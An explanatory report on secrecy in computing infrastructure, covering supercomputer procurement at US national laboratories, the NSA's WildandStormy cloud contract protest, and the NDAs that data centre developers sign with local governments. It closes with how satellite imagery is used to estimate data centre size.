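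Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had divided its early test machines in a similar way. Its *CORAL-2 EAS-3 Deployment (Level-2 Milestone 7907)* describes three small systems on separate networks, one for secret nuclear data and another for work with outside collaborators. Programmers could adapt unclassified and classified programs to the new hardware at the same time.

### Vendor NDAs and cost comparisons

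A laboratory plans a supercomputer years before the chips for it exist, so it needs to know what chipmakers intend to sell. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Request for Information No. HPC-007* (June 2025) asks companies for product roadmaps, rough prices and delivery times for technology for around 2030. A firm whose answer includes proprietary information should sign an NDA issued by the laboratory. If a firm marks pages as proprietary but does not sign, the laboratory promises its best efforts to keep them confidential and may show them only to staff, contractors and officials who need to know and have a duty of confidentiality.

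The public record is also incomplete because the laboratory posts answers to general questions on its website but sends answers about a firm's own technology only to that firm. The laboratory alone decides which questions are general. A Freedom of Information Act request may not fill these gaps, because a private company, Lawrence Livermore National Security, runs the laboratory for the government and buys its equipment, and the act generally does not cover a contractor's own purchasing files.

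Without NDAs, chipmakers would be unlikely to reveal unreleased products to a laboratory. But the agreements also help keep the public from learning more than the total price, which is easy to misuse. Dividing $600 million by El Capitan's 44,544 chips gives about $13,500 each, but this is not the price of a chip, because the $600 million also paid for a network, storage, software and installation. Nobody outside knows how the parties divided the sum. The Next Platform argues that such fixed-price deals are closer to research funding than to profitable sales. If so, a commercial customer might pay considerably more for the same equipment.

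Comparisons of cost by speed also depend on which measure of speed is used. El Capitan cost $400 million per exaflop/s by the speed in the 2019 announcement, $332 million by its latest Linpack score and $215 million by its theoretical peak. An analyst who uses the peak for one machine and the Linpack score for another can make either look cheaper.

The contract price also excludes some of the costs of running the machine. The NNSA's *NNSA Completes Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Exascale Computing Facility Modernization Project* describes a separate project in which the agency upgraded the building's electricity supply and cooling. Outsiders can estimate the electricity bill better than the price of the parts. Running at 29.69 megawatts all year, El Capitan would use about 260,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost $26 million at an assumed $100 per megawatt-hour.

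### How the NSA's WildandStormy contract became public

In July 2021 the NSA secretly chose Amazon Web Services (AWS) for a cloud computing contract called WildandStormy. Microsoft, the other finalist, protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which rules on complaints about federal contracts. The protest made the deal public, as DatacenterDynamics' *NSA re-awards $10bn WildandStormy cloud computing contract to AWS* reports.

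GAO ruled for Microsoft on October 29, 2021, 100 days after the protest, the legal limit. At first it released only a short statement because the full decision was classified, according to Nextgov's *GAO backs Microsoft's protest of $10 billion NSA cloud award to AWS* (2021). FedScoop's *NSA improperly assessed proposals for WildandStormy cloud procurement, says GAO* reported that the details were published later that year.

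GAO's redacted decision, *Microsoft Corporation* (2021), is 34 pages long and includes many details of the purchase. The contract was mainly for cloud services for top secret work, and it lasted five years with an option for five more. The often-quoted $10 billion was a ceiling on orders, and the NSA guaranteed to buy only $1 million worth. Amazon priced a set of sample orders at $482.1 million and Microsoft at $422.2 million.

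The entry test gives a rare indication of the kind of calculation the NSA cares about. Four bidders had to run the agency's software on their commercial clouds. The software performed a breadth-first search, which starts at one point in a network and works outwards, first to its neighbours, then to their neighbours. An intelligence agency could use this to trace who is in contact with whom. The four tests were numbered 24, 36, 39 and 42, and bidders had to complete number 36 within 161 minutes. GAO does not explain the numbers, but they may follow the convention of the Graph500, a ranking of computers by this kind of search, where a problem of scale *n* has 2^*n* points. If so, number 36 had about 69 billion points and number 42 about 4.4 trillion.

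Outsiders can also work out roughly what the tests cost. Amazon was 17% cheaper than Microsoft and would have saved the agency $44,480.99 per run. Dividing the saving by 0.17 gives about $262,000 for Microsoft, which leaves about $217,000 for Amazon. GAO also notes that the tests made up 0.06% of the total evaluated price. For Microsoft that would be about $253,000, which is reasonably close to the first estimate.

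GAO replaced commercial information, such as the number of data centres each company offered, with the word "DELETED" and covered classified information with black boxes. The classified information included the places the data centres had to serve, how far away they could be and how much delay the NSA would accept in the connection. The decision gives the NSA's assumption that a signal travels 124.188 miles through optical fibre in a millisecond. A round trip of one millisecond allows at most 62 miles each way, before any delay in the network equipment. Somebody who knew the permitted delay and the allowance for equipment could draw a circle around an NSA site and look for new data centres inside it, which is presumably why GAO blacked out both.

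The connection delay was also one of the two reasons Microsoft won. Amazon's figures covered only the time the signal spent in the fibre, while Microsoft's also included the delay from network equipment. The NSA compared them directly and gave Amazon credit for the difference. The other reason was that the NSA had wrongly assumed that a separate contract obliged Microsoft to get another agency's approval for new top secret services. GAO rejected most of Microsoft's other complaints and recommended a new evaluation.

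In one of those complaints, Microsoft argued that public building permits for one of Amazon's planned data centres proved that the project was behind schedule. Amazon replied that it had already bought the land and begun construction in November 2020, the month the NSA issued its request for proposals. GAO found the permits consistent with Amazon's schedule. The classified project had left public records, but an ordinary reader could not have connected them to the NSA. Microsoft could because the protest gave its lawyers access to Amazon's proposal.

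The NSA chose Amazon again in April 2022. The agency told Nextgov that it had "reevaluated the proposals and made a new best value decision", according to Washington Technology's *NSA re-awards secret $10 billion contract to Amazon* (2022). Unnamed sources said that Microsoft did not protest this time, GovCon Wire's *NSA Reissues Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Contract Award to AWS* (2022) reported, so the public got no second decision to read. Bid protests are an excellent source, but they happen only when a losing company thinks it can still win.

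### Supplier announcements and construction records

Suppliers sometimes disclose contracts themselves because large orders interest their shareholders. In September 2021 HPE announced a ten-year, $2 billion contract to provide the NSA with high-performance computing as a service. The announcement did not give the number of processors or the computing speed. According to a footnote in the GAO decision, the NSA had first drafted a single tender for cloud services and "hardware as a service". HPE's contract may be the hardware half of that plan, though GAO does not name the company.

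Constructing large buildings also creates public records. The Army Corps of Engineers managed construction of the NSA's data centre in Bluffdale, Utah, and public budget and construction documents put its cost at more than $1 billion and its power supply at 65 megawatts. These figures can be used to set an upper limit on how much equipment the site can hold, but they do not show how the agency divides the power between storage, processors and cooling, or what it has replaced since the building opened.

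### The Energy Department's AI partnerships

The Energy Department has begun acquiring AI machines in a way that may leave fewer documents than CORAL-2 did. In October 2025 it announced several such machines with Nvidia, AMD and Oracle. Argonne was to get Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. Oak Ridge was to get two AMD machines, Lux and Discovery, through a partnership worth about $1 billion in public and private money. A department official told Reuters that the companies would supply the machines and the capital, the department would host them, and both sides would share the computing power.

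Discovery did go through an ordinary tender. *DOE Seeks Proposals to Build Oak Ridge National Lab's Supercomputer 'Discovery'* (Edwards, 2024) reported the request for proposals more than a year before the partnership, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *OLCF-6 Technical Requirements Document* sets out what the laboratory wanted. In January 2026 Oak Ridge published another notice, asking financial firms about lease-to-own arrangements for supercomputer hardware. SamSearch's *Financing Options for Supercomputer Hardware at Oak Ridge National Laboratory* (2026) has a copy, and BidBanana's page on the same notice identifies the machine as Discovery. The laboratory was evidently still considering how to pay for it three months after the announcement.

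The weapons programme has also kept using public tenders for its main machines. Los Alamos National Laboratory's 61-page *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5* (2024) describes a system to be deployed in 2027 for work on the nuclear stockpile. Los Alamos later chose HPE and Nvidia to build the system, which is called Mission. The NNSA also continues to publicise new computers at Livermore, most recently Lynx, which Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) covered in June 2026.

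No comparable request for proposals is publicly known for Equinox, Solstice or Lux. The announcements named the suppliers and, for the Argonne machines, the number of chips, so outsiders can reasonably estimate computing capacity. But they did not include the department's contracts, a price for each machine, or how much computing time the companies would get. The last omission matters most because a company that trains commercial models on a machine at a national laboratory benefits from public land and a public power connection, and taxpayers cannot judge whether the exchange is fair without knowing its terms.

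The Genesis Mission is similarly hard to examine. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to connect the laboratories' computers, data and AI models in a single research platform. The following month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Nvidia, AMD, Oracle, OpenAI and Anthropic. These were memoranda of understanding, which state an intention to cooperate but do not normally commit anyone to a purchase, so there may be no tender or award notice to examine.

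AI companies' models have also reached the laboratories' classified systems. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from all three weapons laboratories, and Los Alamos then moved the machine to a classified network. The company wants to protect the model's unpublished weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the laboratories want to keep their scientists' questions secret, even from the company. Outsiders know that the model is there but cannot tell how much the scientists use it or whether it has influenced any decision about a weapon.

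Governments can share a supercomputer and still disclose the main terms, as they did with JUPITER, Europe's first exascale machine. It is at the Jülich research centre in Germany and scored 1.000 exaflop/s in TOP500's November 2025 list. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing organisation, held a public tender and in 2023 announced a €273 million contract with Eviden and ParTec for delivery, installation and maintenance. It put the total cost, including six years of operation, at €500 million and named the public bodies that would pay. EuroHPC's rules link the EU's share of the computing time to its share of the costs.

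Even with these disclosures, JUPITER's price is not directly comparable with El Capitan's. JUPITER appears cheaper, at €273 million per exaflop/s against $332 million, but its contract includes maintenance, and the NNSA has not published a breakdown of what El Capitan's $600 million covers. Component prices are also confidential in Europe, so outsiders cannot calculate what Jülich paid for each Nvidia chip.

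## Data centre confidentiality agreements with US local governments

A national laboratory normally publishes a tender for a supercomputer. A company building a data centre for AI chips doesn't have to, but it needs land, permits, electricity and water, and often wants a tax break. It therefore has to tell local officials something about its plans long before construction starts, and it commonly asks them to sign an NDA first. NDAs can keep even very large projects secret for a long time. xAI used them with officials in Memphis to conceal details of Colossus, according to the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, and residents learned of the project only weeks before it began operating.

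### From first approach to announcement

While still comparing sites, a developer typically contacts a town's economic development office, Saxena reports. The request for an NDA can come almost immediately. When the developer Oppidan emailed North Mankato, Minnesota, to ask whether the city could sign one, the city agreed five minutes later, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (2025). In Pennsylvania, Talen Energy required an NDA before it would meet with the supervisors of Anthony Township, Huangpu reports in *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements*. One supervisor, Craig High, refused to sign and learned months later that the company was planning a data centre.

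Landowners get similar requests. In March 2025 three men offered Timothy Grosser and his son $10 million for their 250-acre farm in Mason County, Kentucky, on behalf of an unnamed "Fortune 100 company". Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, reports that the men wanted an NDA before they would describe the project, and that even if the Grossers had signed, they would have learned the buyer's name only after a public announcement. The Grossers refused, but 18 of the 20 owners who received offers agreed to sell. Kentucky exempts records about a prospective business site from disclosure, so records requests by a resident and NBC News failed. However, the regional power cooperative's records showed that a new customer wanted transmission upgrades for a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031.

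Data centre projects usually have a code name, and the company behind them usually works through a front company. In Rosemount, Minnesota, officials referred to Meta's project as "Project Bigfoot" for more than a year, and Meta dealt with them through a company called Jimnist LLC. One Meta representative wrote to the University of Minnesota under the alias "Ken Confidential". The city approved a development plan and rezoned the land without publicly saying that the project was a data centre.

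Beaver Dam, a Wisconsin city of 16,000, took even more decisions in this way. Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* (2026) reconstructs the sequence:

- **December 2023.** The city's development corporation signs an NDA with a shell company, Balloonist LLC.
- **July 2024.** The city council votes 12–0 for a predevelopment agreement with another shell company, Degas LLC.
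- **November 2024.** The council creates a special tax district to help fund the development.
- **February 2025.** The development corporation announces a "potential data center project" but does not name the company.
- **April 2025.** A news report identifies Meta as the likely owner.
- **December 2025.** Meta confirms it.

The agendas and minutes of the two council meetings do not mention a data centre, but the tax district agreement does. A resident who read the agreement could have learned about the data centre three months before the announcement.

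Balloonist also signed an NDA with Menomonie, on the other side of the state, in February 2024. Two months later, the city council changed a land use ordinance so that "warehousing" included data centres. More than a year after that, the city announced a $1.6 billion proposal. After residents objected, the mayor put the project on hold and the council reversed the ordinance change.

Open-meetings laws generally require public notice when a majority of a council or board meets, which should make such plans public earlier. In Oklahoma, however, developers briefed members of public bodies one or two at a time, so that there was no quorum and no public meeting was required. Emails obtained by The Frontier, an Oklahoma news site, show that a Claremore official offered to arrange a meeting with a single county commissioner "to avoid quorum prompting a meeting notice". In May 2025, more than a year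 after Claremore officials had signed an NDA with the developer Beale Infrastructure, the city council approved an equipment agreement with a Beale shell company and a contract to supply the site with power. The public learned of the data centre in December.

Some financial forecasts reveal part of what an NDA hides. Sand Springs, Oklahoma, annexed 827 acres in June 2025, and its city manager signed an NDA about Google's project there that October. The annexation lets the city collect a 2% fee on the site's electricity, and the city expects the fee to raise $100 million over 25 years. That averages $4 million a year, which implies about $200 million in annual electricity sales. At an assumed $100 per megawatt-hour, the site would draw about 230 megawatts on average. The actual price could be much lower, in which case the site would draw more.

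### Typical clauses

Agreements differ in how they define confidential information. Amazon's contracts with Stafford County, Virginia, from 2018 and 2020 cover nonpublic information that relates to or comes from the company if Amazon marks it as confidential or if it "reasonably should be considered as confidential". Uphaus, in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*, found the same wording in nearby Fredericksburg. Huangpu found very similar language in an agreement between Amazon and Rick Siger, Pennsylvania's secretary of community and economic development. Officials have to guess what the company would consider confidential, and cautious ones will say nothing. Stafford's 2023 agreement with the Potomac-Stafford Land Company is easier to comply with because it covers only information that one party has identified as confidential or proprietary.

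Many agreements also cover public records requests. The local government promises to disclose as little as the law allows and to tell the company about a request before releasing anything, giving it what some contracts call a "reasonable opportunity to prevent disclosure". In Minnesota, Farmington's agreement with the developer Tract lets the company seek a protective order from a court. A city official told the Minnesota Star Tribune that Farmington had not used those terms to prevent or delay the release of public data.

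Other clauses forbid officials to disclose that talks are taking place. Amazon's March 2023 agreement with Pima County, Arizona, required the county to keep the existence of their discussions secret unless Amazon consented in writing or public records law required disclosure, according to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026). Beale's agreement with the city manager of Coweta, Oklahoma, went further and made the NDA itself secret. Under a clause like that, an official asked about plans for a data centre in town cannot answer directly, and residents do not know which records to request.

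The agreements can last for years and bind people who have never read them. Farmington's ran until October 2026 even if both sides ended it early. Matt Heinz, an elected supervisor in Pima County, told NBC News that he did not know the county's NDA covered him until a developer's spokesperson called to accuse him of breaking it.

It is unclear what a company could do to an official who broke a confidentiality agreement. Some of the Oklahoma contracts let the developer sue, sometimes in another state, while others contain no means of enforcement. Jeremy Telman, a contract law professor at Oklahoma City University who reviewed several of them for The Frontier, doubted that they were enforceable and thought officials would have a strong free speech defence. But few officials will want to test that in court, so the threat of a lawsuit can still keep them quiet.

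### How common the agreements are

Reporters and researchers have counted NDAs in several states, mostly by filing public records requests. Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby of the University of Mary Washington in Virginia produced the best-known figure, and AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development* describes what they counted. WLRN's *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* gives a count for Louisiana.

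| Place | Who counted | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Bonds and Newby | Localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre | 25 of 31 had an NDA |
| Louisiana | Gulf States Newsroom and Type Investigations | NDAs signed by elected officials since early 2024, for any kind of project | At least 54 |
| Wisconsin | Wisconsin Watch | Major data centre projects | 4 of 7 had an NDA |
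| Minnesota | The Minnesota Star Tribune | Cities with a known data centre proposal | 8 of 12 had signed one |
| Pennsylvania | Spotlight PA | Data centre NDAs signed by township, county and state officials | At least 8 |
| 14 states | NBC News | Data centre proposals | A majority of more than 30 |

The Virginia figure is 25 of 31 localities, although WLRN and Wisconsin Watch both report it as 25 of 31 projects. A county with ten data centres and one NDA therefore counts the same as a town with one of each. The figure may be too high because Amazon also signs NDAs when it looks for warehouse sites, so some of the agreements may be unrelated to data centres. Bonds believes it is too low because a local government can define an NDA in a way that keeps it out of the records it must disclose, and nobody knows which error is larger.

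The Louisiana total is a weaker measure of how many projects involve an NDA, because it has no denominator, it includes other industries, and one project can produce many agreements. In Wisconsin, a fifth community, the town of Beloit, signed an NDA after the count. Wisconsin Watch also found that communities without an NDA were not always open about proposed projects. The village of DeForest signed none, but its staff worked with the developer QTS for seven months before they announced a $12 billion proposal.

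All these counts miss projects that are still secret. The Minnesota Star Tribune could question only cities with a known proposal, and Hermantown, near Duluth, refused for a year to say that its "Project Loon" was a data centre. The newspaper established this from public records. Even so, in every count that also gives a total, more than half of the places or projects had an NDA, which supports Bonds's description of NDAs as "standard practice".

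### "Project Lightning" in Rapides Parish, Louisiana

In December 2024 officials of Louisiana Economic Development, the state's business recruitment agency, began signing NDAs with Applied Digital, a data centre developer based in Dallas. The contracts used the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". The site was 300 acres near Boyce, a town of about 1,000 people in Rapides Parish. Residents began to hear rumours in late 2025, but officials did not answer their questions or told them the details were confidential.

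The England Economic and Industrial Development District, the state-created board that negotiated the deal, also signed NDAs in January 2026. According to WLRN, the signatories eventually included every member of the board, the parish assessor and at least five state senators. The board approved the deal with little discussion at a public meeting on April 23, and the state announced it in May, 17 months after the first NDAs.

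Much of the basic information about the project then became public. Now called Delta Forge 1, it will cost $3.6 billion, draw 300 megawatts in its first phase and receive a state sales tax break on equipment. It could begin operating in mid-2027. In June residents packed a town hall in a Boyce gym to ask about water, power and the environment. Officials and company representatives said an outside study had found negligible environmental impact but that they would not release the study, and people in the crowd shouted "They signed an NDA!"

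Residents might have agreed with that study's conclusion if they had read it, but without it they had to take the word of the people who had negotiated the deal. Each side also blamed the other for the secrecy. Ralph Hennessy, the board's executive director, said that Applied Digital had required the NDAs. Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, said that his company generally lets local officials decide how to inform the public, although officials who have signed an NDA have little room to make that decision.

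### The Roanoke Rambler's lawsuit over Google's water

A small news outlet in Virginia had more success with a narrower question. In June 2025 leaders of Botetourt County announced that Google had bought 312 acres in an industrial park for a possible data centre, after 18 months of talks. A draft water agreement that leaked in July provided for 2 million gallons a day, rising to 8 million if the site expanded. But the county, the city of Roanoke and the Western Virginia Water Authority blacked out those numbers when they released records, citing a clause in the state's public records law about "proprietary information".

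Henri Gendreau, founder of the Roanoke Rambler, asked a court to order the water authority to release the water-use figures. He wrote the petition himself, paid $86 in filing fees and argued the case at a hearing of about an hour on October 16. He gives his account in the Rambler's *Google Strives To Keep Data Center Water Use Secret*. The authority submitted an affidavit from Aaron McGarry, a senior director at Google, who said that competitors could use the figures to infer the project's size and design. Gendreau replied that Google already publishes each of its data centres' water use in annual reports. He also argued that Google did not own the figures because they described a public utility's plans.

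Judge Leisa Ciaffone ruled for him on November 5. The authority had to prove that the exemption applied, and she found that it had not done so, because an estimate of water use is not something Google owns, makes or sells. The authority's director had testified that it would publish actual water use once Google became a customer. Ciaffone thought this would be too late, since information that arrives "when the ink is dry on the deal is useless".

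The Virginia Court of Appeals twice declined requests from the authority and Google to intervene. In February 2026, with a contempt hearing scheduled for March 3, the authority released the contracts. Under the terms reported in the Roanoke Rambler's *Water Authority Releases Google Data Center Records Ahead of Scheduled Contempt Hearing*, the authority will supply 2 million gallons of water a day by January 2028, with capacity for 570,000 gallons of wastewater, and Google may later ask for up to 8 million gallons of water a day. The authority's largest customer, a Coca-Cola bottling plant, uses 260,000 gallons a day, so Google could use between eight and 31 times as much. The final figures matched the leaked draft.

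Google was right that competitors could infer something about a data centre's size from its water use. If the site takes in 2 million gallons a day and discharges 570,000, the other 1.43 million presumably evaporate. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so the site could remove about 150 megawatts of heat this way. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so this is also an estimate of the site's power use. It is a rough one, because the contract sets a maximum rather than an average and a data centre can also shed heat without evaporating water. Competitors could learn more about the project's size from Google's permit applications, filed a month before the release, which described three data centres with a total of nearly a million square feet.

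The circuit judge's ruling does not bind other Virginia courts, and the appeals court only declined to pause the order, without deciding what "proprietary" means. Google and the authority said the ruling was the only one in the state to reject the exemption for a data centre's water use, and warned that it would harm economic development throughout Virginia. A similar dispute arose earlier in The Dalles, Oregon, where the city called Google's water use a trade secret. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the local district attorney ordered the city to release the records, and the city then sued the newspaper that had requested them.

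WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* reports that nobody has yet disclosed how the Botetourt site will get its electricity, and that the utility, Appalachian Power, has signed its own NDA. The water authority's director said that its earlier NDAs with businesses had ended when each company announced its project. Google's was the first to continue after the announcement.

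### The defence and its critics

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, gave Spotlight PA the usual reasons for secrecy, which are land prices and competitors. Local officials worry about competition too. Tyler McHugh, who runs Mason County's industrial development authority, said he would gladly tell everyone what he knew, but that a public controversy could drive the company away.

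Developers gain this bargaining advantage partly at the public's expense. Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026), written for the data centre industry, acknowledges that NDAs and shell companies can help developers win better deals on land and subsidies or play one location off against another. Annie Harala, who chairs the St. Louis County board in Minnesota and signed an NDA over the Hermantown project, has since concluded that the agreements pit counties against each other. The bargaining argument for secrecy also mostly stops applying once the developer owns the land, but the agreements often last much longer.

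Cummins gives a more technical reason for NDAs, which is the risk of insider trading. Applied Digital's shares trade publicly, so an unannounced data centre may be inside information, and an official who bought shares or tipped off a friend could break the law without realising it. Signing an NDA at least makes the official aware of the risk. This concern is reasonable, but it does not justify an agreement that lasts many months, because information stops being inside information once the company announces it. An Applied Digital executive told North Dakota legislators that the company's NDA there lasted only about six weeks, until it entered the permitting process.

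Susan Bourgeois, head of Louisiana Economic Development, argues that NDAs make companies more forthcoming and allow more officials to join the talks. The Mason County attorney called NDAs the only way for elected officials to stay informed. But in Arizona, Tucson's leaders said Pima County's NDA had kept them uninformed until late in the process, although their city would have supplied the water and power. According to Wisconsin Watch, staff in a New Mexico county negotiated over a $165 billion project under an NDA while the elected officials knew nothing about it.

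Bourgeois also said that without NDAs her agency's work "just doesn't happen", but some projects contradict this. West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, is getting a $10 billion data centre without an NDA, and its government has posted the water and power agreements, land appraisals and signed contract on its website. The city of Chaska, Minnesota, refused to sign an NDA with CloudHQ, but the company continued talks and won preliminary approval. These examples show that some companies will build without an NDA, but not how many others would have gone elsewhere.

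Residents may still have concerns about a data centre when officials are open about it, as those in West Feliciana do about water, noise and tax incentives. But secrecy has made some disputes worse. In Saint Charles, Missouri, the mayor spent months asking a developer to let him share details of "Project Cumulus", without success. Residents strongly opposed the project, its backers withdrew, and in August 2025 the city banned data centre construction for a year.

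The most acceptable reason for these agreements is to protect trade secrets. Kenny Havard, West Feliciana's parish president, would accept an NDA for proprietary information but not for land sales and tax incentives. Diorio, who defends the agreements, has suggested limiting how long they last or which topics they cover. Boondoggle's *The Secret Cost of Data Centers* rejects even limited agreements, calling economic development NDAs "corrupt under any circumstance".

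Open-government lawyers raise the more basic objection that a contract cannot override a public records law. Minnesota advocates made the same argument about Farmington's NDA, and Chaska's informal policy against NDAs rests on it. In Oklahoma, Reginald Armor, an assistant district attorney in Wagoner County, found that Beale's standard agreement was written for private businesses. He called its ban on revealing "the existence of any discussions" overbroad and added that individual commissioners cannot sign binding contracts for the county. After he circulated a memorandum in October 2025, no county official signed the agreement.

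At least one court has taken a similar view. In a 2025 case about footage from licence plate cameras, a judge in Roanoke ruled that Virginia's records law overrides a locality's contracts with third parties (Cardinal News, 2025). The requester still lost the footage because the vendor's system deletes it after 30 days and the lawsuit took longer.

Delay and cost limit what the Minnesota argument can achieve. When a Farmington resident asked for correspondence about Tract's project, the city first quoted her $7,000 for copies. It later reduced the price to $371, but that covered only some of what she wanted. Officials may also stay silent despite a records law. Larry Padora, a county commissioner in Pennsylvania, signed an NDA after his solicitor told him that the state's records law made the agreement pointless. He still did not name Amazon as the planned user until the announcement.

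### State and local restrictions

Pima County's supervisors changed their NDA policy after a dispute over "Project Blue", Amazon's $3.6 billion data centre proposal near Tucson. A leak to the news site Arizona Luminaria had revealed the company's role, and Tucson's city council had rejected the project. According to AI Now Institute's *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development*, all NDAs now expire 90 days before any county body votes on a project, and officials must disclose all the details.

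The rule lets a developer compare sites in private but gives residents time to respond before officials commit. In Rapides Parish it would have required disclosure by January 23, 2026, the same month the local board signed its NDAs. In Beaver Dam it would have ended the secrecy in spring 2024, nearly a year before the announcement. But it applies only to Pima County's own votes, so it would not help if a city, a utility or the state made the important decisions.

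Attempts to ban these agreements statewide have mostly failed. Miller (2026), in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, counted bills in more than a dozen states by August 2026, but only Delaware's had cleared the legislature. Minnesota's failed on a 32–32 tie in the state senate. One senator who opposed government NDAs voted against it because he wanted a ban for all industries. Another senator, Grant Hauschild, represented Hermantown, which had not yet disclosed its NDA or the data centre. Oklahoma's bill died without a hearing, and its sponsor said legislative leaders feared it would keep businesses away.

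Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) would bar state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that withhold information from the public about data centres of 100 megawatts or more. WBOC reported that any such agreement would be "void and unenforceable". The bill passed the senate 20–0 and the house 37–3 in June 2026, but it is unclear whether it has become law. LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026) lists it as enrolled, meaning both chambers have passed the final text, but shows no signature. It was not among the four bills on large energy users that Governor Matt Meyer signed on August 26, according to WGMD's *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation* (2026).

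In August 2026, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro, acting without the legislature, banned the agencies he oversees from using NDAs on data centre projects, WLRN reported. The order does not cover townships and counties, which make most zoning decisions. A bill that passed the state house 171–31 would reach them indirectly by limiting a tax exemption to data centres whose developers pledge not to use NDAs. As of August, the senate had not voted on it.

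North Dakota's Senate Bill 2406 would bar a developer that had an NDA with an agency from obtaining a permit or zoning change from that agency, and the developer could lose a permit it already held. *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed* (Beach, 2026) reports on a hearing held on September 1, the day before a special session began. Governor Kelly Armstrong testified that existing records law already prevents officials from signing NDAs, and that it made no sense to punish a company for an official's violation. He supported an amendment to allow agreements about information that state law already treats as confidential. Tim Mathern, the senator who introduced the bill, replied that breaking the current law has very little consequence.

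Mathern's argument is stronger where the developer demanded the NDA, as Hennessy said Applied Digital did in Louisiana, because a company that risks losing its permit will stop asking for one. But the penalty could also hurt residents and workers who were counting on the project, and it would be excessive for a minor agreement that hid nothing important.

### Company pledges

Companies have acted faster than most legislatures. Microsoft announced on March 18 in *Putting communities first* (2026) that it would end NDAs with local governments. Urban Milwaukee's *Microsoft Ends Secrecy Deals With Local Governments on Data Centers* (2026) reported that the company was also looking for active agreements to terminate. Microsoft will continue to use NDAs when it buys land, so a landowner may still have to keep a sale confidential even when the local government is free to discuss the project.

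Amazon followed on October 2, the day after Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle. He requested copies of their agreements and asked whether anyone had used them to refuse public records requests. Amazon also promised to disclose information about projects as early as possible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon ends secret data center pacts and pledges $1 billion*. But Infobae's *Amazon dejará de usar acuerdos de confidencialidad con gobiernos locales* (2026) reported that the change applies only to future agreements. Amazon's pledge is therefore weaker than Microsoft's, since officials who have already signed may still feel bound.

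On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, OpenAI pledged to avoid NDAs with public officials and publish construction plans, but only for future sites that it both owns and operates. It may still protect security details, trade secrets, proprietary information and anything competitively sensitive. The last category is broad enough to include the water figures that Google fought to withhold in Virginia. In the elections, voters had supported restrictions or rejected pro-development proposals in 40 of 41 local data centre measures, according to *Η OpenAI δεσμεύεται για διαφάνεια στα νέα data centers της* (InfoCom, 2026). OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had planned the announcement before the results (Bass, 2026, *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*).

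By mid-November Google had also promised to end or phase out the agreements, according to Focal News' *Amazon, Microsoft, Google to end NDAs with local governments on data centers* (2026).

The largest gap concerns partners and contractors, who often sign in place of the technology company. Farmington's agreement was with Tract, Coweta's with Beale and Hermantown's with Mortenson, a construction firm. An official in Wharton County, Texas, signed one with VisionFirst Advisors, a contractor linked to an Amazon project. Infobae reported that Amazon did not answer Wired's question about contractors who negotiate for it. Saxena found that an OpenAI project in Wisconsin is still covered by two confidentiality agreements between its partners and a state development agency. This project is probably the data centre in Port Washington, whose city government told Wisconsin Watch that it had signed no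 NDA.

The pledges also do not stop a company from asking an agency to redact figures under a records exemption. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI made the pledges voluntarily, so a town has no obvious way to enforce one unless the company repeats it in a contract.

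## Estimating the size of data centres in Abilene and Horinger from outside

Confidentiality agreements and redactions can keep a data centre's electricity and water figures out of public records, but anyone can buy a picture of the building from above. Epoch AI, a research group, combines these pictures with permits and company statements to estimate the size of large AI data centres. In late November 2026 its public database covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

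The estimates rest mainly on cooling equipment, which is too big to fit indoors at most modern AI sites. Someone who can identify and measure it can work out roughly how much power the computers can use. The estimate is more reliable when it can be checked against documents, and there are many more of these for the campus that OpenAI and Oracle use in Abilene, Texas, than for Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia.

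### Finding and recognising a site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the search for a data centre usually starts with a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or a commercial database. These often give only a rough location. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked through satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the site because its buildings resembled an Amazon data centre already identified in Indiana. The search for Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, also turned up new Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

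A large flat roof could equally belong to a warehouse or a factory, so the researchers look for a combination of features:

- **Cooling equipment.** These are rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building.
- **Backup generators.** They look like rows of plain boxes alongside the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
- **A substation.** In the United States it is normally an open grey lot full of electrical equipment. In China it is often inside a building, with cables coming out.

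The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* advises that a big building with only lorries and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. It puts the minimum resolution for identifying most of these features at 50 centimetres per pixel, and small fans require sharper images. A recent image of that quality costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 metres per pixel, which are too coarse for counting fans but frequent enough to show when builders cleared the land and put on the roof.

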